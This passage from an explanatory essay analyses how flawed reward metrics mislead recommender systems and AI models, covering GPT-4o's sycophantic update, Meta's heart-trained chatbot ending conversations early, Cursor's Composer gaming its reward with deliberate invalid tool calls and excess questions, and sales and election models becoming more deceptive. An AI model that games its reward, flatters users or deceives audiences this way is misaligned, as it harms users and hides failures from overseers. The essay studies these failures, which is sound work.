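One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix is five of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing only revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, value rises, levels off and then falls quickly.

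Their main theorem is stronger, and shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause the loss. In the effort example, c cannot fall below zero, so the value never drops below 4.47. With logarithms in place of square roots, the loss would have no limit, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero. The harm from an omission therefore depends on how well people can do without the missing thing, so a fitness plan with no sleep is dangerous in a way that a dull feed with no variety is not.

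An agent may also have partly absorbed the real goal. Wang and Huang (2026) allow for this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which applies a 1991 finding by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easily measured ones. If the agent's behaviour follows the metric and the true value equally, c in effect gets half its proper weight, and the value is 5.27. The agent still neglects c, but much less.

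Neth (2026) also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit something entirely, when a proxy might instead include every attribute in a simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues respond in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) that such proxies can be catastrophic too. In a simpler model of theirs, a railway junction has two switches, and an agent agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives its highest score to the one in which two trains collide. If the agent optimizes strongly enough, it will choose the collision. This proves that a catastrophic proxy can pass a test of overall accuracy, but not that training is likely to produce one. The model also leaves out later revisions. The railway would presumably fix the agent after the first crash, but that would not undo the harm to the passengers.

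A small error in a weight can also do more harm than it does in the effort example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses metrics that reward a goal but also give a little credit for steps toward it. Suppose a dating app's metric gives 100 points when a user finds a partner and only 5 for each day of browsing. A user who finds a partner may stay away for a year, so success earns about 0.3 points a day, while browsing earns 5. A system that maximizes this metric will therefore keep people browsing.

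### When regular updates keep value rising

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask whether a person can prevent these losses by revising the proxy while the machine works. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately, since it might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score. They therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it wastes no resources and lowers omitted attributes only to raise those in the proxy.

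At each update, the person must then choose for the proxy the attributes where an extra unit of resources would currently add the most value. As long as the world stays close to its current state, any increase in the proxy is a real improvement. The guarantee fails further from that state, so the machine mustn't change the world much between updates. A machine that works twice as fast needs updates twice as often.

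In the effort example, suppose that a = 8 and b and c are both 1, for a value of 4.83, and that the metric has room for only two terms. More effort would help b and c most, so the engineers choose √b + √c as the metric. The system moves effort out of a, and the value climbs to its maximum of 5.48 when all three are equal. If nobody intervenes, the system continues until a is zero, and the value falls to 4.47, below where it started, even though the score has risen the whole time. To stop the system at the maximum, somebody has to keep watching a, which is no longer in the metric.

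People must also remain able to change the proxy or turn the machine off. If the machine can also hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, the updates eventually lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice.

Facebook's 2018 formula clearly failed the condition on speed, since the largest correction took three and a half years.

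### Why more behavioural data may not help

In the effort example, the engineers could measure b as soon as they thought of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a flaw that is harder to measure. Someone at a party may eat a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it. A well-meaning host who judges by what the guests eat will refill it anyway. The company in the paper's model has the same problem, because it cares only about making users happy but can observe only what they do.

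Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the model treats the considered side's preferences as the real ones. After each item, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". Otherwise the considered side decides whether to leave. The considered side still wants more after each item with probability q, called "span". An item the user really wants is worth v, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. For people who choose to open the app,

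expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q describe the part of the session that the user wanted. The terms with p describe the extra items watched on impulse, which bring no benefit and cost W each. Here are three feeds with v = 3 and W = 1:

| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
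| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from two items to five. One more than doubles the user's benefit and the other cuts it by three quarters, but an A/B test that measures session length would show the same increase for both. If moreishness rises to 0.8, sessions reach six items and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, the considered side decides not to open the app at all, so the company would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

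Engagement and benefit can also diverge even when people aren't acting impulsively, if a feed takes longer to give them what they came for. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This is essentially Goodrow's bow-tie case, and Goodrow gave feedback on the paper.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, since a billion long sessions would fit either explanation. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the most plentiful signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Somebody has to decide which behaviour reveals what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) made that decision explicit in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, with a method they ran on millions of Twitter users. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*,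 the method uses people's use of the "see less often" control to infer how strongly likes, retweets and other actions indicate value.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other clues. The content is probably moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, or if many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break. Even a small survey can show whether people are happier or less happy after longer sessions. If engagement and satisfaction usually rise together, the company can safely rely heavily on its behavioural data.

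But each clue depends on an assumption about users. Counting visits works in the model because the user's considered side decides whether to open the app. If people open it out of habit or because of a notification, high retention doesn't show that they are glad they came.

Users can sometimes correct the system by refusing some of its recommendations. In an example from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), someone wants calm music while working, but the platform benefits when music plays for longer. If this person lets lively music play for ten songs and calm music for only five, they must refuse the lively music more than half the time before the algorithm does better by recommending calm music. YouTube's "not interested" button likewise worked best for accounts that pressed it every time.

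### Mixing safe and risky items

Sometimes a recommender system fails because it never learns what a person would love. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items at each visit. Popular items give everyone a moderate benefit. Niche items suit very few people, but those few love them. If 1% of users are fans of a niche item, they each get a benefit of 99 from it and everyone else gets −1, so its average benefit is zero.

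Engagement in this model means choosing one of the two items instead of leaving. If popular items have a benefit of 1, users shown two of them choose one on about 84% of visits. Replacing one of the popular items with a niche item lowers the figure to 76% for most users and raises it to nearly 100% for fans. When fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. A choice counts the same whether the user is delighted or mildly satisfied, so the fans' enjoyment barely affects the metric.

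The remedy is to show new users one popular item and one niche item and see which they choose. A fan will almost certainly choose the niche item, so if a user passes it over once, the platform can go back to recommending popular ones. Most users therefore get a weaker selection for only about one visit. If the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises the average benefit by 53.4%. A platform that values only the current visit would lose 10.6% of its engagement and would probably reject the policy.

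The policy improves value without measuring it, which is useful when survey answers are scarce. But the size of the gain comes from the assumption that the fewer fans an item has, the more they enjoy it. If only 0.1% of users were fans, their benefit would be 999. Fans receive nearly all the gain, and most other users end up very slightly worse off. Real platforms also have thousands of niches, so a new user might need many trial visits. Besbes and colleagues leave that case, and preferences that change or conflict, to future work.

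Their model also assumes that people choose what is best for them, which Kleinberg and colleagues deny. If some of the risky items are like potato chips, the trial will show what each user can't resist rather than what is best for them.

### Creators respond to the new metric

A revised metric also changes what people produce. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier model creators who decide how much quality and how many tricks, such as clickbait headlines, to put into their work. Both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort. Viewers dislike tricks, however, and won't watch something that leaves them worse off than watching nothing.

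Suppose a viewer's benefit is 1 plus quality minus tricks, and the platform ranks videos by engagement, which is quality plus tricks. A video with quality of 0.5 and no tricks gives a benefit of 1.5 and scores 0.5. If tricks take no effort, the creator can add 1.5 units, raising the score to 2 and reducing the benefit to zero. A creator who doesn't do this will rank below one who does. If the platform recommended videos at random, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and viewers would get a benefit of 1. So engagement ranking can leave viewers worse off than random recommendations, even though it rewards quality. This result assumes that all viewers tolerate tricks equally. When viewers differ, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random recommendations.

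In the model, quality and tricks rise together, because a creator who uses more tricks needs more quality to keep viewers from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues found some support for this in the survey data from the Twitter audit, where angrier tweets tended to have more likes. The correlation was only 0.13 in the ranked feed. Likes are also themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that anger attracts likes.

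Making tricks harder doesn't reliably repair a metric. In one version of the model, it lowers the average quality of what people watch, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula, as X has done, may raise quality by making the formula easier to game. Viewers wouldn't necessarily benefit, since the extra tricks can cancel out the extra quality.

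Ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, at least when viewers differ enough and creators have had time to adapt. An ordinary A/B test would miss this because it can't show how creators adapt. But quality is hard to observe, and AI-generated content adds another difficulty. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models how creators' use of generative AI distorts the mix of content, and finds that none of the payment schemes it considers fully removes the distortion.

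### Conditions for repair

These models suggest that a revision will repair a metric if people notice the flaw, can measure what is missing, give that measurement enough weight, and do all this faster than the flaw grows. A company, or an outsider with access to its data, could test each condition.

People can't rely on the metric to reveal its flaw, since the score may rise the whole time. Partnership on AI recommends qualitative research because a company that doesn't know what is happening to its users can't know that it should measure something new. Warnings came partly from an engineer's doubts at YouTube and a publisher's complaint at Facebook. A company could test its monitoring by making the feed slightly worse in one respect for a small group of users and seeing whether the staff who watch for problems notice without being told.

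The new measurement doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that during reinforcement learning, a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the initial average, because the system tends to avoid low-scoring outputs. The exception is an excellent output that wrongly gets a low score. Overrated outputs are more dangerous because the system favors them. A good test would therefore compare predicted satisfaction with new survey answers for the items that the system ranks highest.

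Retraining a predictor of human ratings may not be enough to repair it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses language models trained using such a predictor. The model shifts toward answers that the predictor overrates, especially where the predictor had little data, and developers then retrain the predictor on the model's answers. Errors in one round can therefore affect the data for the next.

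The requirement that the new measure carry enough weight is fairly lenient, since in the effort example a quarter of the proper weight recovers half the loss. Facebook still didn't meet it with "bad for the world" posts, because it gave sessions priority. We can test whether a company meets this requirement by checking whether it has ever kept a change that improved the new measure and permanently lowered the old one.

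For speed, a simple calculation is enough:

flaw after a revision = flaw after the last revision × growth since then × (1 − share removed)

The flaw shrinks over time only if the factor by which it grows between revisions, multiplied by the share each revision leaves behind, is less than one. If each revision removes 82% of the flaw, that growth factor must stay below about 5.6, and if each removes half, it must stay below two.

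Wang and Huang give a reason to expect the number of aspects of quality to grow faster as AI agents gain tools (programs they can call). Each tool adds something that can go wrong, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 aspects to check, and twenty create at least 210. A team that can measure five aspects per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55 with ten tools, but at most 100 of the 210 with twenty.

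They conclude that reward hacking is "not a correctable bug". Their theorem shows that an agent with an incomplete metric falls short of the ideal, but this is true even of the metric that recovers 82% of the loss, so the theorem doesn't show that revisions don't help. Counting aspects also treats them all as equally important, so a team that measures the most important ones first would lose less than these numbers suggest.

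## What has happened when chatbots and agents were trained on user signals?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within five days. That was much faster than Facebook, which took three and a half years to make the largest correction to its 2018 formula. OpenAI also published two accounts of what it had changed and why its tests missed the problem.

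### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates models such as GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves, much as the weights in a ranking formula affect what appears in a feed.

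The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree).

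Changes that pass when tested separately can still fail when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.12 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.08 points, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Yet OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It relied on the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong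 call".

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the restoration took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second account, OpenAI promises to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. That gives expert judgement a veto over user feedback, as YouTube did for flat-earth videos.

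A thumbs-up is also a less grounded signal than a rating of a video. People rate a video after watching it, which is all the video was for, but someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about quitting a job usually hasn't followed it yet. The thumbs-up therefore mostly measures how the answer felt to read.

### Judging versions by return visits

OpenAI says in its accounts that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail. It draws on interviews with more than forty current and former employees, four of whom said that the April version, called HH inside the company, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important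 measure at OpenAI. When Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used it.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results.

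It is also unclear whether the average user minded the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the A/B testers liked HH, but OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. One of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. People who complain in public aren't a random sample, so OpenAI may have withdrawn a model that most of its users would have continued to rate highly. If so, the correction depended on people who could see what was wrong with the answers, and an automatic outer loop that maximized average ratings would have kept HH.

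The five-day correction was also only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company stayed with GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI didn't release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August, so users had a sycophantic model for more than four months.

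The Times found nearly fifty cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how much a particular reward contributed. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would surely have had these symptoms without a chatbot. But a small A/B test judged by averages would probably miss harm to such a small share of users.

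Return visits are an especially doubtful measure for such users. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Either way, a company can't treat frequent use as evidence that someone is doing well.

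Experts told the Times that GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers can now choose its personality. As at Facebook, the correction came under pressure once it seemed to reduce usage.

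Chatbot companies had already shown that they could increase retention by optimizing for it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, built a reward model from signs of engagement in its users' conversations. The chatbot generated several possible replies, and the reward model rejected those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

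By comparison, Kuaishou's questionnaire system raised its retention measure by about 0.04%. Much of the difference is probably because Chai was improving a small, early language model, while Kuaishou was improving a mature recommender. Another possible reason is that a chatbot can write whatever reply the user is most likely to answer. Neither of Chai's numbers measures whether users were better off.

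### Training on "love" reactions

Meta tried a more specific signal, the "love" reaction, which users of its Meta AI chatbot give by holding a finger on a reply and choosing a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more of these reactions. They argued that paid expert raters may not share ordinary users' priorities.

They chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. As with people who write long comments, the correlation may not be causal.

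Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers took a million examples, raised the proportion with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict whether a reply would get one. Its predictions worked well for comparing chatbots. Across ten earlier versions that had not been trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

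Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), which came from models trained on experts' judgements. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
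|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction says that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but in the version with the 28% gain, the helpfulness score fell by 16% and the safety score also fell. Part of the drop in helpfulness may reflect the real disagreement between experts and users that motivated the project, but the farewells are harder to defend.

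People often give a heart reaction to end a conversation on a good note, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Chatbots trained on these reactions said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the most strongly trained version repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye.

The farewells explain very little of the gain, though. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% should increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the change in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Some of those users may have welcomed the warmth, but warmth also made GPT-4o's flattery attractive,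 and the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading conversations and counting words, and admit that this won't scale to subtler changes. When they reduced the weight to 0.1, they saw no repetitive goodbyes and judged the balance healthy. However, this version still had about 60% of the larger weight's increase in "bye", with only about a third of its increase in hearts, so the smaller weight hid the problem more than it removed it. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

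Training on hearts led Meta's chatbot to try to end conversations that weren't over, while OpenAI's signals produced HH, which employees thought was too eager to keep people talking. These faults are almost opposite, so a company that had learned to watch for one could easily have missed the other.

### Code suggestions that programmers accept

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has had more success with user signals. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that the company wanted fewer bad suggestions because they distract programmers.

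They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance that the programmer will accept is p, then

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Under Cursor's reward, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model doesn't have to calculate this chance explicitly. This kind of reinforcement learning needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor sends a new version to users and collects the data for the next training step within two hours.

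The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303, so the number of useful suggestions would rise slightly and the number of useless ones would fall by about 30%.

The reward worked well partly because it penalized suggestions that programmers rejected. If Cursor had counted only accepted suggestions, training would have pushed the model to show one at every keystroke. It also helped that programmers can judge a short piece of code immediately and have little reason to accept code they don't want. The signal still isn't perfect, since they sometimes accept code with a mistake in it.

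### Loopholes in a live coding agent

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. This is closer to what Silver and Sutton have in mind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

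In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and Composer responded about 10% faster. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than whether the user accepts it, because the user has had time to discover if the code doesn't work.

Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in the reward. It has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%. Trying the task then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

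The second loophole was subtler. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking them, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases the agent had found a way to earn zero instead of a likely penalty. Cursor had deliberately given Tab the same option, which made sense because a programmer who hasn't asked for anything loses very little when Tab makes no suggestion. But someone who has given Composer a task still needs it done.

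Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get things done and will object, which makes each hack "a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads "by definition" to a better model. Goodrow used the same phrase about watch time. Both arguments assume, without showing, that the measure captures what users want.

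The loopholes give the argument only partial support. Users presumably disliked the broken calls, but Cursor's system had discarded those examples, so the users' dislike didn't affect the reward. Cursor caught the excess questions by watching the editing rate, and somebody had to decide that a falling rate was bad. Still, Cursor found and closed both loopholes, and with a new version every few hours, it could respond quickly. Cursor doesn't say how long either loophole stayed open.

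Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, which would make the feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

A salesperson and a customer often have different goals, unlike a coding agent and a programmer, whose goals mostly match. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news. The title refers to competitors gaining an advantage by giving up something they value.

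The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty people with different biographies, each of whom gave their thoughts and picked a pitch. The researchers trained the pitch-writing model to write more pitches like the winning ones. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. The other tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions.

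The table shows the results for text feedback. The second column shows the trained model's win rate against the original, in percentage points above 50%. GPT-4o judged whether each message was deceptive.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Kind of deception | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
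| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| News posts, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| News posts, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Some of the deception was easy to miss. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful. The rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered both training methods and five kinds of harmful content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour as well as deception.

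The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised deception by only 5.7%. The election figures also come from two different models. The largest number, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in news posts, does come from the same model and method as the 7.5-point gain beside it. That rise was from about 17 posts in every 1,000 to about 48.

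Two results also fit poorly with the idea that the models became deceptive because deception helped them win. In the sales task, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more often. In the news task, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. Fine-tuning may have made the models less truthful for some other reason.

Another limitation is that the audiences were simulated. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased. On average, though, disinformation in the election task didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in news posts fell slightly. They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result, so the trained model's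 descriptions seem to be more persuasive to real people too, but it doesn't show that real people would keep rewarding the deception.

A real customer who finds that the case isn't silicone may return it or leave a bad review, whereas the simulated customers chose a pitch and never found out. A company that trained a sales agent on completed sales would have much the same problem, because a sale is recorded before the customer can check the product, even though sales are on Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals. Waiting to see whether customers kept the product would help. Voters and readers have no such simple check, since someone who believes a false death toll may never learn the correct one.

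Researchers have also studied models that learn to manipulate the people who rate them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" as early as 2021.

### Predicting satisfaction with AI answers

Companies that don't want to rely on thumbs and hearts can try to infer satisfaction from what people do after reading an answer, but the older rules for doing this don't transfer well. In ordinary web search, someone who spends more than thirty seconds on a page has probably found it useful. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* points out that when an AI overview appears above the search results, a visit that long could mean either that the overview failed to answer the question or that it answered it so well that the person became curious and read on.

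The researchers therefore had a language model interpret each action in context before predicting a rating. They used 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine, whose users had rated the overview from one to five. On searches held out for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ratings, compared with 0.41 for the best older method. By the squaring rule, the predictions account for about 22% of the variation in ratings instead of 17%, which still leaves most of it unexplained.

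The comparison also included several automatic measures of whether an overview was faithful to its sources. These correlated with user satisfaction at only 0.03 to 0.08, while measures of whether the overview addressed the question reached 0.32. The faithfulness measures may be poor, or most overviews may have been about equally faithful, which would keep the correlations low. But a company that rewarded only predicted satisfaction would probably do little to make its answers more faithful, much as Meta's prediction of hearts did little to favour true replies over false ones.

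### Dots and Muse

The newest consumer agents do more than answer questions. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 to compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2 and can now sign in to websites. A separate feature, for Plus users in the United States, completes purchases within ChatGPT if the user approves. Altman told Ortiz that the limited launch in September would help OpenAI learn how people use the agents.

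Public statements don't make clear what signals either company uses to train or judge these agents. Meta knows how to train a chatbot on user reactions, but that doesn't show it trains Muse this way. OpenAI has been more explicit about ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked.

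That would be a good objective for an agent like a Dot, which can finish a task while its user does something else. But OpenAI says in the same statement that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH had done well on daily returns four months earlier. The measure may be even less informative for an agent that acts without waiting for a request, because the agent can bring its user back by sending a message, even when there is nothing worth coming back for.

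## Which lessons carry over to agents with grounded rewards?

A fitness agent much like the one Silver and Sutton describe could have a reward that depends on the user's steps, sleep and resting heart rate, with the user rating their satisfaction from one to five every month. This agent would differ from a video site's recommender in at least seven ways that affect how easily people can correct a bad reward. Some of these differences make the agent safer and others make it riskier, so the lessons from recommender systems carry over only in part.

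### Who picks the goal?

The fitness agent is safer than YouTube's recommender because its user states a goal, whereas YouTube has to guess what viewers want from what they watch. Someone who types "improve my fitness" is also expressing a considered preference, before facing a temptation such as a bowl of potato chips. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, an essay about Silver and Sutton's earlier argument for single rewards, says that any user should be able to state their goals and have the algorithms follow them. The advantage shrinks if the company adds its own goals, such as getting the user to renew a subscription.

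A stated goal also gives people something to check the system against, which recommender systems mostly lack. *Aligning recommender systems as cause area* (Vendrov, 2019) argued that the big platforms optimize metrics only weakly correlated with what users care about. An engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommender replied that they didn't know what it would mean for such a system to be "aligned", or how anyone would measure it. The engineer thought the system was already aligned in the basic sense that people would surely prefer its recommendations to random ones.

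The engineer had a good argument against relying on what people say they want. People ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix followed their stated preferences and more of them cancelled, it isn't clear what the company should conclude. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it has a reason to offer what people think is worth paying for. Vendrov later accepted that the evidence for specific problems with recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative".

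Researchers can compare two feeds even though nobody has a single score for how well a feed serves its users. Milli and colleagues did this by asking people which tweets they wanted to see, and doing better than random is a very low standard. The lack of a single score is much less of a problem for an agent helping someone pass a Spanish exam, because the user has already said what success would be.

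### Results instead of attention

The second difference is that the agent's reward depends on results instead of attention. This also makes the agent safer, because most people want results like good sleep for their own sake, unlike watch time. The benefit is smaller for fitness than for an exam.

But a measurement can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the first eight people to use an agent that learns when to send activity suggestions. In the half hour after each opportunity to send one, they took an average of 125 more steps than in their first week, when the agent sent none. They may have walked more because they had just joined a study, and they may have walked less later in the day.

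*Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week trial of a fitness app with an AI coach. Daily steps rose by about 1,680 from their level before the trial, but people with the coach gained about 690 fewer steps than people with a control version of the app, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent rewarded for the increase in steps would have earned a high reward, even though the comparison with the control group gave no evidence that the coach increased steps.

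Platforms deal with this problem by running A/B tests on millions of people. An agent with one user can only vary what it does from day to day and compare the results.

### Twelve ratings a year

The third difference, how soon the result is known, makes the fitness agent riskier. Platforms see a click at once, and Cursor usually gets feedback on a coding session within an hour, but the effects of a bad training plan can take months to show.

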